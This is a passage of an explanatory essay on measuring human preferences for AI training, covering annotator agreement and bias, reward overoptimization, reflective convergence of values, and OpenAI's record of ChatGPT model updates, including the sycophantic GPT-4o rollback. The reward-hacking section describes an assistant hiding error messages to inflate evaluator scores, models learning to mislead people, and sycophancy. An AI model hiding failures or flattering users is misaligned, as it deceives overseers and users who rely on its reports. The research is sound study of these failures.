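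More labels per comparison raise the ceiling. With $p$ at 0.82, the majority of three annotators is right 91% of the time and the majority of five 95%. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that one annotator agreed with the researchers 72% of the time and the majority of three 77%. This roughly matches the calculation, which predicts 78% for the majority of three if researchers and annotators are equally accurate.

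But the calculation assumes a true answer exists, and the same figures could arise without one. If 82% of people firmly preferred one answer in each pair and 18% the other, two annotators chosen at random would also agree 70% of the time. Nobody would have made a mistake, the "true answer" would be the majority's taste, and collecting more labels would only measure the split more precisely.

The calculation also treats every comparison as equally hard. Suppose everyone agrees on 40% of pairs and people split evenly on the rest. Overall agreement is again 70%, but the best possible reward model matches only 70% of labels because it can only guess on the evenly split pairs. With 70% agreement, the best possible model can therefore match anywhere from 70% to 82% of labels, depending on how the disagreement is spread across pairs.

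The equation has a second solution, $p = 0.18$, because annotators who are wrong 82% of the time agree with each other just as often as annotators who are right 82% of the time. An error rate that high would be extreme, but milder shared mistakes are common, and high agreement doesn't reveal them.

### Length, format and style

*Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's RLHF textbook, lists known biases in preference labels, including a liking for long answers, certain formatting and answers that agree with the user. The opening of an answer can also influence the choice more than it should. Speed can matter too, since users may think a model less intelligent if it replies too fast.

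Patwardhan and colleagues changed how GPT-5 presented its work by prompting it to check its files for correctness and layout, avoid unusual characters and cut excess words. Experts' preference for GPT-5's work rose by 5 percentage points. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. Better content may explain part of the gain, because they also prompted GPT-5 to check for correctness. Layout is also part of the job, so a client who rejects a report full of black squares isn't biased.

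Style is difficult to correct for. A developer could subtract points for length, which would help if annotators mistook long answers for thorough ones. But Zhang and colleagues found that people often disagree about how much detail they want, so the penalty would also override the preferences of those who like detail.

The winner can also depend on whether annotators rank answers or rate them. Suppose two annotators give the panicking student's warm reply 4 out of 5 and the blunt one 3, while a third gives the warm reply 2 and the blunt one 5. The warm reply wins two votes to one, but the blunt reply has the higher average rating, 3.67 against 3.33. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research by Ali and colleagues showing that the rating scale and the handling of disagreement can both change how a trained model behaves.

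### Telling goals from mistakes

An annotator who always picks the longer reply may want long replies and choose well, or want accurate replies and mistake length for accuracy. They may even want short replies and choose badly every time. All three explanations predict the same choices, so watching the annotator for longer wouldn't show which one is right.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a person's behaviour is compatible with any goals at all, if we allow for strange enough mistakes. The paper describes a person as a reward function, which represents their goals, and a planner, which turns those goals into actions and contains all their biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

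Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, doesn't identify the person's preferences either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that the person has no goals and acts from fixed habit, or that they want to do exactly what they do and never make a mistake. A realistic account of their goals and biases takes a longer program. Reversing both the goals and the way the person pursues them gives another explanation, about as simple as the realistic one, in which they want the opposite and always fail to get it. These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, and nobody has defined precisely what counts as reasonable.

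Developers therefore need assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and can't get them from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative. People make them about one another all the time and often agree on who is being irrational, so they can still understand each other despite this difficulty. RLHF already relies on one such assumption, that mistakes are random. But if annotators consistently mistake length for accuracy, the reward model learns their mistake as a preference, and more labels of the same kind would reinforce the error.

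### Rewarding the appearance of success

Annotators can also go wrong because they see only part of what a model did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software while an evaluator reads the log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. If a program is missing from the log, the evaluator doesn't know whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failed installation.

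Suppose the evaluator scores a visible failure at −5, a hidden failure at −10 and a skipped installation at 0. If they think a silent log has a 20% chance of hiding a failure and otherwise means the installation was skipped, they score it at −2 on average. Hiding a failure therefore raises the score from −5 to −2, even though the evaluator would rate it lower than a visible failure if they knew about it. Hiding raises the score as long as the evaluator thinks the chance of a hidden failure is below 50%.

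Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In another of the paper's examples, a successful installation leaves no message, so a distrustful evaluator assumes that the assistant skipped it. Training then favours long logs that prove the work was done, even though the evaluator would prefer not to read them. Lang and colleagues call the first problem *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*. They prove that a model trained to look best to the evaluator will show at least one of them if the behaviour that looks best isn't actually the best. The proof assumes that there are unlimited comparisons and that the same events always look the same to the evaluator.

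A developer who knew what evaluators believed could correct for some of this. Lang and colleagues tried this correction in four small simulations where ordinary RLHF failed. It found the best behaviour in three of them, though in one of those only by luck. In the installation example, even perfect knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs isn't enough. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was ready to hide errors, so the developer can't tell from the evaluator's choices how much the evaluator would mind that readiness.

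*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found a similar effect with human evaluators. Training with an imperfect reward taught models to persuade people even when the answer was wrong. When training rewarded only correct answers, or programs that passed every test, people's mistaken approvals rose much less.

### Pushing too hard on an imperfect score

An imperfect reward model can still be useful, as long as training doesn't optimise its score too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how much is too much. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, trained language models to score well on the smaller ones, and checked the results with the large one.

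True quality first rose and then fell. Let $d$, the distance from the starting model, be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The gain in true quality closely followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The first is for best-of-$n$ sampling, where the model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one, and the second is for reinforcement learning. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted to the results, and this $\beta$ is not the penalty weight in RLHF. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, quality under best-of-$n$ peaks at a distance of 5 with a gain of 2.5, and the gain falls to zero at a distance of 10.

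Random noise in the scores explains only part of this. If half the variation in scores is noise, about half of any apparent gain is false, but true quality still rises. For quality to fall, the reward model must make systematic errors on unfamiliar answers. For example, if longer answers tended to be better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

Larger reward models and more data raised peak true quality. Penalising distance from the starting model, the usual precaution, had only the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the quality available at a given distance. Gao and colleagues also estimated the benefit of collecting fresh labels during optimisation. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same distance into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, adds $\beta d \log k$ to true quality. Going from one round to two helps as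 much as going from two to four, so more rounds keep helping, but each adds less than the last.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods such as DPO. Correcting for response length didn't prevent it and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given amount of data allows. With $M$ comparisons and a permitted divergence of $K$, the largest gain grows roughly in proportion to

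$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

A developer should therefore let $K$ grow in line with $\log M$. A smaller $K$ wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Quality improves very slowly with more data. In the simplest version of the formula, doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best quality followed this slow growth closely, even when random noise had reversed about a third of the labels.

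This supports the engineering view in one way, since developers can estimate when to stop. But Aouad and colleagues also used a large reward model in place of people, so both sets of experiments measure only the gap between a reward model and its labels. Gao and colleagues point out that over-optimisation can also exploit the gap between the labels and what people meant. They give the example of a simulated robot hand in early research on human feedback, which learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

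### What better measuring tools can fix

Written rubrics, which replace one overall judgement with a list of specific criteria, reduce disagreement the most. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test of professional work with about 71 criteria per task, each stating the value or property that a grader should find. Experts agreed 99.8% of the time on a selection of the weightier criteria, so disagreement hardly limits measurement when the questions are this specific.

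Much of the disagreement then moves to writing the rubric. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts wrote their own rubrics for business questions. The rubrics averaged 10.7 items, and two experts' rubrics typically differed by 3.6 items. Fewer than half of the pairs of experts' scores were within ten percentage points of each other. A rubric also doesn't prevent over-optimisation, because a model can satisfy every item and neglect whatever the list leaves out.

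AI judges make labels much cheaper, and they can inspect more than a hurried person would. The judge in MKA opens the finished files, looks at the pages and runs code to check spreadsheet formulas. It agreed with experts on 96.2% of the selected criteria. Inspecting the work this way reduces the problem of partial observation when the evidence exists and the developer gives the judge access to it.

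AI judges are less dependable when a rubric leaves room for judgement. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared AI graders with teaching assistants on up to 56 student projects, using 22 shared criteria worth 100 points. The average difference between the AI's and the teaching assistants' marks ranged from 14 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 48 for GPT-6 Sol. Claude Opus 5.5 marked projects about 41 points lower than the teaching assistants did, but its marks correlated most strongly with theirs (0.74). It could therefore be useful for choosing the better of two projects, but not for judging whether either is good enough.

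An AI judge can't raise a limit on agreement that comes from differences in taste, and it may hide the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges consistently named a winner even when people were divided. The judges also gave models lower scores for asking what an unclear request meant or for refusing an unsafe one.

Expert labels mainly remove mistakes caused by lack of knowledge. For HelpSteer3, annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science answers and software engineering experience to judge code. But experts also differ in taste. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked professional designers to compare AI-generated designs. The designers agreed with each other about as much as people do about food and films, and they agreed more on typography and layout than on colour harmony. Zhu and colleagues put the ceiling for a single designer at 74%. A small model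 trained on the designers' choices reached 61%, and none of nine ready-made AI judges and scorers got above 55%.

Experts can also disagree about principles. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) traces disagreement among mental health experts to their different clinical philosophies. Averaging their scores can't reconcile those philosophies, and more experienced experts might hold them even more firmly.

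Developers could also judge replies by longer-term outcomes instead of immediate reactions such as the thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI used in its GPT-4o update. They could ask the panicking student a week later how the presentation went. Outcomes can expose what an evaluator missed, since software that failed to install won't run even if the log looks clean. They also make it harder for a model to be rewarded for flattery that feels good only at first. But outcomes arrive slowly, sometimes after the company has replaced the model, and a presentation can go well or badly for reasons unrelated to the reply. Someone also has to decide what counts as a good outcome, since the warm reply might help the student sleep better while the blunt one leads to a better mark.

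## Would people's preferences agree after reflection?

Better measuring tools would still record only what people want now, when they may be misinformed or new to the question. Some philosophers think a better guide is what people would want after learning the facts and thinking hard. If those considered preferences agreed, developers would have a fixed target despite today's disagreements, and some of the changes in people's answers over time would be progress towards it. Otherwise, developers would still face the same conflict after people had reflected, with better arguments for each side.

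### What people would want if they knew more

The idea of judging conduct from an improved point of view goes back at least to David Hume and Adam Smith. In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth made it precise by proposing that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine how events affect everyone, is impartial and consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. Firth's definition gives each moral question a single answer only if all such observers would react alike. Richard Brandt soon objected that they might not, since two people with different upbringings could know the same facts and still feel differently about them.

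In 1986 Peter Railton used a similar device to explain what is good for a particular person. He imagines an adviser who is that same person with full information and flawless reasoning, and asks what the adviser would want the actual person to want. In one example, Lonnie falls ill while travelling and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A Lonnie who knew this would want him to want clear fluids instead.

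Advisers of this kind can disagree without causing trouble when a model can give each person a different reply. But their agreement matters for rules that apply to everyone, such as a rule on whether a model may write tailored political messages.

John Rawls proposed a procedure that real people can at least begin. A person starts with considered judgements, which are those they made while well informed, calm and with nothing to gain (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reflective Equilibrium*). They look for principles that account for these judgements, then revise either until the two fit. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) give the example of someone who thinks average well-being should be as high as possible, then hears an argument that eugenics would raise it. This person can keep the principle and ignore the feeling that eugenics is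 wrong, change the principle, apply it less strictly, or come back to the case later.

Ideally, people would consider every plausible principle and every argument for it, but nobody can. Rawls accepted that even one person's reflection might not have a unique stopping point. In later work he hoped for a more limited agreement, an "overlapping consensus" in which utilitarians, Kantians and religious believers support the same liberal political principles for different reasons. A behaviour specification could rest on this kind of agreement, even though people's deeper values would still differ as much as before.

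### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligent AI, proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that an AI should pursue what people would want after reflection. He gives the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so giving Fred box A would follow his request without helping him. Yudkowsky wants an AI to work out what all of humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we want to be, and had matured further together. The AI would then act on the wishes that agree.

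Yudkowsky names three things that make extrapolated wishes harder to act on. *Spread* means the AI can't predict the wish, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* means the wish contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse the banana if they got it and complain if they didn't. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are today.

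Where people's extrapolated wishes conflict, Yudkowsky would consider how strong and clear each wish is, as well as how many people hold it. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might block a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring about a specific future. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand, the AI should stop people from destroying cheesecakes but shouldn't fill their lives with cheesecake.

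Yudkowsky thinks the AI should leave options open if the outcome depends on decisions humanity hasn't made yet. To look for agreement, it could vary how far it extrapolates people's wishes and try one alternative order of steps. If that failed, it should stop safely and visibly rather than force an answer, because humanity may not want anything coherent. A LessWrong page also called *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes his later clarification that the name means the AI should act only on the parts of people's wishes that cohere, and doesn't assume that their wishes will cohere.

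Yudkowsky expects some agreement because many disputes rest on factual mistakes or poor reasoning, which better thinking would remove. He also argues that hostile wishes tend to cancel out, since groups that hate each other want opposite things, while people who wish everyone well want much the same thing. But he thinks it quite unlikely that there is one grand moral theory for everyone to discover. He offers his proposal as a starting point, which humanity's extrapolated wishes could later replace. The proposal would therefore find only a partial target beneath people's current preferences, and people would have to decide the rest.

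### Different routes to different ends

People might still disagree after careful reflection, either because they started with different views or because their reflection followed different paths. Baumgaertner and Lassiter studied both possibilities by simulating ten agents that each use a principle to sort cases. A case is a list of yes-or-no features, and a principle is a central case plus a limit on how much an acceptable case may differ from it.

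Suppose two agents both start with YYYN and accept any case that differs from it in at most one of the four features. They then meet NYYY, which differs in two, but both have the intuition that it is acceptable. One agent moves the centre of its principle to NYYN and the other moves it to YYYY. Each change is the smallest that brings the new case within the limit. But the two agents now disagree about 6 of the 16 possible cases, although they began with the same principle and had the same intuition.

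In the simulations, agents with different starting principles reached close to ten different results on average. Agents who shared a starting principle agreed more, but the more intuitions the agents had, the more they diverged, because each clash between an intuition and a principle forced another choice. They came close to a single result only when they also shared the order of cases, the share of cases that prompted intuitions, the usual way of resolving clashes, and a view of which features mattered most. Baumgaertner and Lassiter consider it very unlikely that real people would share all of this.

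The agents in these simulations never talk to one another, and the researchers suspect that discussion would bring the results closer together. Judges, for example, stay consistent partly by following earlier rulings. Freivogel (2023) used a different model in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* and also found no unique result, but reflection did increase agreement. Simulations can't show which model is more like people, but they do show that reflection can bring people closer to agreement without making them all agree.

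Some evidence suggests that order affects real people too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study in which professional philosophers' judgements depended on the order and wording of the cases, and neither reflection nor expertise in the subject reduced the effect. Defenders of Rawls's method reply that people who know about such effects can correct for them. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon adds that two people who reach different conclusions can look for where their reasoning diverged and ask who made the better choice there. If neither made a mistake, both may be justified. That is a good answer for someone deciding what to believe, but a developer may still have to write one rule for both people.

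### Whether the improved self should decide

Even if everyone's improved selves agreed, their actual selves might not accept the result. The philosopher Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that full information could change a person so much that their actual self would have no reason to defer to the person they became. Railton's account partly avoids this problem because the adviser considers what would be good for Lonnie as he is. But Lonnie's case is easy, since he could understand the advice in a minute and would probably follow it.

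Yudkowsky would give an extrapolated wish less influence the further it is from the person's present views. When one human acts on another's behalf, he would go no further than the other person would readily accept, and if that person has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He would give a powerful AI more freedom, because people's present feelings are also a poor test of whether a future is good. Many Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and he expects any good future to contain something that would horrify people today. He considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or switch the AI off. This would protect people from a disastrous extrapolation, but the judge might also reject a better future because it conflicts with today's values.

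Somebody must also decide what counts as an improvement. Rawls allowed people to discard judgements in which they had little confidence, but this rule is less neutral than it sounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with far-right commitments who feels some pull towards equality and liberty but isn't confident about either. Under Rawls's rule, this person could discard the judgements that reflection might have strengthened.

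Yudkowsky tries to judge people's preferences by their own standards. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred, the AI should follow his belief. By the same reasoning, if someone hoped to become more ruthless, the AI should work out what they would want if they were. Yudkowsky admits that 80% of humanity might turn out to be selfish and vote to exclude the other 20%. He still wouldn't write a list of rights into the first version, because the programmers would be imposing their own morality on everyone.

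He also accepts that different reasonable ways of starting the process might lead to different stable results, each best by its own standard. The choice of method could therefore affect where reflection ends, just as the choice of voting rule decided the winner in the 60–40 case. He says he would be content with any result that was good to live in. The objection is weaker when reflection only means learning uncontroversial facts, such as which box contains the diamond, because almost everyone would rather have that box, whatever else they value.

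### Agreement after discussion

Nobody can observe an ideally informed population, but researchers have measured what happens when ordinary people learn and talk for a few hours or days. Their results need careful reading because people can agree on a statement, on the fairness of a procedure or on values, and one kind of agreement doesn't guarantee another. For example, committee members who disagree about a decision can all approve the minutes as accurate.

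The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling, which measures people's positions on policies. Organisers survey a representative sample, give participants balanced briefing material, let them talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. In 2019 more than 500 registered American voters spent a long weekend discussing five national issues this way. On the proposals that had most divided them, Democrats and Republicans moved considerably closer together than those in a control group that stayed at home.

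Discussion can also help without producing agreement on the answer. Christian List, Fishkin and colleagues found that people's rankings came closer to being single-peaked after deliberative polls, especially on less prominent issues. Single-peaked rankings prevent majority cycles, so a developer could then combine the preferences more easily.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, largely from Google DeepMind, tested whether AI could help people reach agreement. They ran experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of five. Each person privately wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafted several group statements, and a reward model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used a voting rule to choose which drafts to show. The members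 ranked those drafts and criticised the winner, then ranked the system's revised versions.

Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, who were trained for the task but not professionals, 56% of the time. This measures agreement on a statement. To measure agreement in people's positions, Tessler and colleagues subtracted the minority's share of each group from the majority's, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. The average score rose by about 8 points after the discussions. One person changing sides in a group of five can add 40 points, so the rise is roughly equivalent to one person joining the majority in every fifth group. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't change when people only read and rated one another's opinions, without a mediator.

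Participants sometimes preferred the group's statement even when they said their views hadn't changed. They reported no change in 60% of rounds and a move closer to the group's view in 30%, yet in two-thirds of rounds they chose the group's final statement over their own original one as the best expression of their present view. Some may have found that the statement expressed their opinion better than they had. Tessler and colleagues also suggest that people may endorse a statement because it came from a fair process, as a form of "settled disagreement", in which case they agree on the procedure.

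Tessler and colleagues ran a virtual assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, in which separate groups discussed the same nine questions. If reflection leads towards a common answer, groups that never meet should move in the same direction. There was some evidence that they did on five of the nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. The evidence for the other three shifts was weaker, and opinions on Brexit didn't move. The study found no sign that bias in the AI's statements explained the shifts.

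An hour of discussion allows only a little reflection, and the assembly had no expert testimony. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic discussion. Those relationships might matter for convergence too, since people who never meet have less reason to keep looking for terms they can all accept. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that researchers have done relatively little empirical work on how well AI mediation tools perform. According to Tessler and colleagues, research on ordinary citizens' assemblies has found that some make opinions more alike and others make them more polarised.

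### Asking which values are wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, came closer to asking about values themselves. They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three messages to a chatbot: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son refuses to do his homework, and one from someone asking what weapons the 6 January rioters used.

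GPT-4 interviewed each participant about what the chatbot should consider in its reply. It turned the answers into a card that described a value by what a person pays attention to when acting on it. Participants who opened with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder" had to explain what they would look for in a real choice. The resulting criteria included whether the chatbot could help the girl find people with more life experience and whether it could encourage her to make her own decision.

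Participants then read stories, also by GPT-4, about someone who moved from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues call a new value wiser if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old one, because the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it against something else. When a majority agreed that the new value was wiser in a given context, the researchers drew a link to it from the old one. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values, 100 links and only one small cycle. When participants saw their own value beside one that others considered wiser and one that others considered less wise, 89% said its position was fair.

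The 89% figure measures acceptance of the procedure and its outcome. The graph's links measure agreement on values, but the method made agreement easier to find. Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 write each story to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that this could introduce the model's biases. A stricter test would give other participants an equally persuasive story in which someone moves the opposite way. The graph also links fewer than 3% of the 3,570 possible pairs of values, which leaves few chances for a cycle to appear. The researchers left out the cases where a real conflict remained, about 4% of the total.

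The questions were also about how to answer the girl, not whether abortion is wrong. Two people who would vote for opposite laws could both want a chatbot to listen to her and help her think. The answers are therefore weak evidence that moral views converge. But a developer mostly needs to know how a model should reply, and people may agree on that more than their politics suggests.

### What would show convergence

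Existing studies measure how preferences change after a short period of reflection, but convergence is a claim about where they end up after much more. Researchers could test it more directly by following people for months and randomly assigning some to hear the arguments in one order and some in the reverse. If considered preferences converge, the gap between people should keep shrinking as they learn more, and both orders should produce the same preferences. Those preferences should also last. If a group agrees at the end of a session but has split again months later, its members were probably responding to the occasion.

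The participants would need to come from different societies and differ from one another much more than British or American voters do. Klingefjord and colleagues name Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates as places where their method might perform differently. If an AI mediates, different groups should use models from different companies, because people who use the same model might converge on the opinions in its answers.

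The clearest evidence against convergence would be well-informed people who have heard one another's best arguments and agree on the facts, but still divide into camps that further discussion doesn't change. A lasting difference between people who heard the arguments in two different orders would also count against it, because their views would then depend on the order. Opinion could also stop shifting while a minority still disagreed. If support for reducing the prison population rose to 75% and stayed there however long people talked, reflection would have enlarged the majority but left a quarter of the population unpersuaded.

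After reflection, people could well agree on some questions and not on others. Opinions on prisons changed in an hour but opinions on Brexit didn't, and nearly everyone already rejects blackmail by an AI assistant. Developers could treat a question as settled if separate groups keep reaching the same answer, and plan to keep consulting people about the others.

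## What the record of deployed model updates shows

If people's preferences about AI models were converging, companies' corrections should get smaller and rarer each year, and companies should seldom reverse them. If preferences keep changing, companies should keep facing new requirements. If users disagree with each other, companies should reverse some of their changes, because a change that pleases one group soon draws complaints from another. These predictions can be compared with the notes OpenAI has published since 2024 on changes to ChatGPT's models.

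### How a flattering GPT-4o passed its checks

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best documented of these changes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company made the update and why it released it.

OpenAI had launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT the previous May and had since released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. For these updates, staff often tested many small training changes separately and then combined them in one model. The training rewarded answers for several qualities, such as being correct, safe, in line with the Model Spec and popular with users, and the weight given to each quality shaped the resulting model.

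The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory, and incorporated fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Changes that each pass testing alone can fail when combined, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score the flattering reply 3 points higher, and the ratings carry 10% of the weight. The honest reply wins by 0.6 points. If one change moves 7 percentage points of weight from the main signal to the ratings, the honest reply still wins by 0.32. After three such changes, the ratings carry 31% of the weight and the flattering reply wins by 0.24.

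The combined model got generally good results on OpenAI's fixed tests. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with other people's, and users seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. No release test measured sycophancy, although staff were already researching emotional reliance. Some employees who try out each model by hand thought this one felt slightly off, but they were worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported flattery.

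OpenAI released the update because the numbers were favourable, despite its testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call". The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was flattering people and also validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

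The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so the rollback doesn't show that anyone had changed their mind about how a model should behave. The intended behaviour had stayed the same, and training failed to produce it, in a clear case of over-optimisation. The episode is more worrying for how preferences are measured, because the A/B test favoured the worse model and the only contrary evidence was the impressions of a few employees. OpenAI repaired the fault within days of noticing it, which meets the standard of correctable behaviour, but it noticed the fault only after the release.

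OpenAI promised to let faults in behaviour block a release, to add tests for sycophancy, to let volunteers try some models early, and to explain the known limitations of even small updates. It has kept the last promise only in part. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) lists limitations, including that replies in Japanese and Korean can sound stilted. The release notes for smaller updates in February, March and May 2026 have no such list. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on the safety tests for its August 2026 models, covers emotional reliance and self-harm but contains no test of sycophancy. OpenAI may well run one privately, but outsiders can't use these reports to track sycophancy from one model to the next.

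### Twenty changes in nineteen months

GPT-5 was OpenAI's next big attempt to reduce flattery. At its launch in August 2025, the company reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% in tests designed to provoke them. It also removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT with no transition period, as Willison noted. Users objected, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised on Reddit to bring GPT-4o back for paying users. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

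OpenAI spent much of the following year adjusting that style. According to 9to5Mac, it promised warmer and more natural answers from GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) announces shorter answers that keep the model's warmth and leave out "gratuitous emojis". OpenAI revised that model three weeks later and again in June, when it called the result "much more fun to talk to" (Hall, *OpenAI just updated how ChatGPT’s most-used model works again, details here*). OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) promises that the model will give more focused answers and correct users when simply agreeing wouldn't help. In November 2026 OpenAI set a date for retiring GPT-5.6 too, and fans called its replacement inferior (Blake, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, 2026).

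Each change can be a correction, a reversal or a new demand. A *correction* brings a model closer to something OpenAI already wanted, as the GPT-4o rollback did. A *reversal* undoes an earlier deliberate choice. A *new demand* is for something that OpenAI's earlier aims didn't include. This section leaves out updates that only made models more capable.

| Date | Change | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 28 April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws the flattering GPT-4o update | Correction |
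| 6 June 2025 | OpenAI withdraws an update to the length of o4-mini's answers after its monitoring tools flag more content | Correction |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o and flatters less | Correction |
| August 2025 | GPT-4o returns for paying users | Reversal |
| 12 September 2025 | Model Spec: agents should keep to an agreed scope and disclose side effects | New demand |
| 3 October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant gets training to recognise signs of distress | New demand |
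| 27 October 2025 | Model Spec: guidance on delusions, mania and users' real-world relationships | New demand |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 is warmer, with more ways to set its tone | Reversal |
| 18 December 2025 | Model Spec: principles for users aged 13 to 17 | New demand |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant becomes more conversational | Correction |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant becomes more "measured and grounded" | Reversal |
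| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o again | Reversal |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant refuses less and moralises less | Correction |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant uses fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" | Correction |
| 5 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant gives shorter answers with fewer emojis | Correction |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant gives fewer overly long or bullet-heavy answers | Correction |
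| 24 June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant becomes more fun to talk to and better at grasping intent | Correction |
| 6 August 2026 | GPT-5.6 gives more focused answers and corrects users more readily | Correction |
| 18 August 2026 | Model Spec: more on relations with teenagers, false premises and being clear about a model's limits | New demand |
| November 2026 | OpenAI sets a retirement date for GPT-5.6, and users ask to keep it | New demand |

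The twenty changes were ten corrections, four reversals and six new demands. The first ten and the last ten each took about nine months, so OpenAI isn't changing its models' behaviour any less often. Corrections rose from four in the first half to six in the second, new demands fell from four to two, and each half had two reversals.

Several of these labels are debatable. A model can be both conversational and measured, so the February change may not have reversed the January one. GPT-5.1's warmth may have corrected an accidental coldness in GPT-5. If both changes count as corrections, only two reversals remain, both about whether GPT-4o should be available. But GPT-5.3 partly undid earlier caution, and the January change could be a return to GPT-5.1's tone. Adding those two to the original four would make six reversals.

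The record since March 2026 looks most like convergence. It shows no reversals on this count, and the corrections to style are all compatible with one another. The gaps between new default chat models have also grown, from 63 days to 93 and then to about 110, though three gaps are too few to establish a trend. But OpenAI has corrected the same fault repeatedly. It promised tighter answers on 5 May, reduced "overly long or bullet-heavy" ones on 28 May, and promised tighter formatting again in August. Either the earlier fixes were incomplete or people's idea of a short answer had changed. OpenAI doesn't publish measurements of its models' tone, so outsiders can't tell whether the corrections are getting smaller.

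Emojis followed a similar course. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o now used them more readily. Two months later it reported that early testers thought an updated version used fewer. By January 2026 users could set the level of emojis themselves, and in May OpenAI reduced the default again.

### What OpenAI changed about comfort

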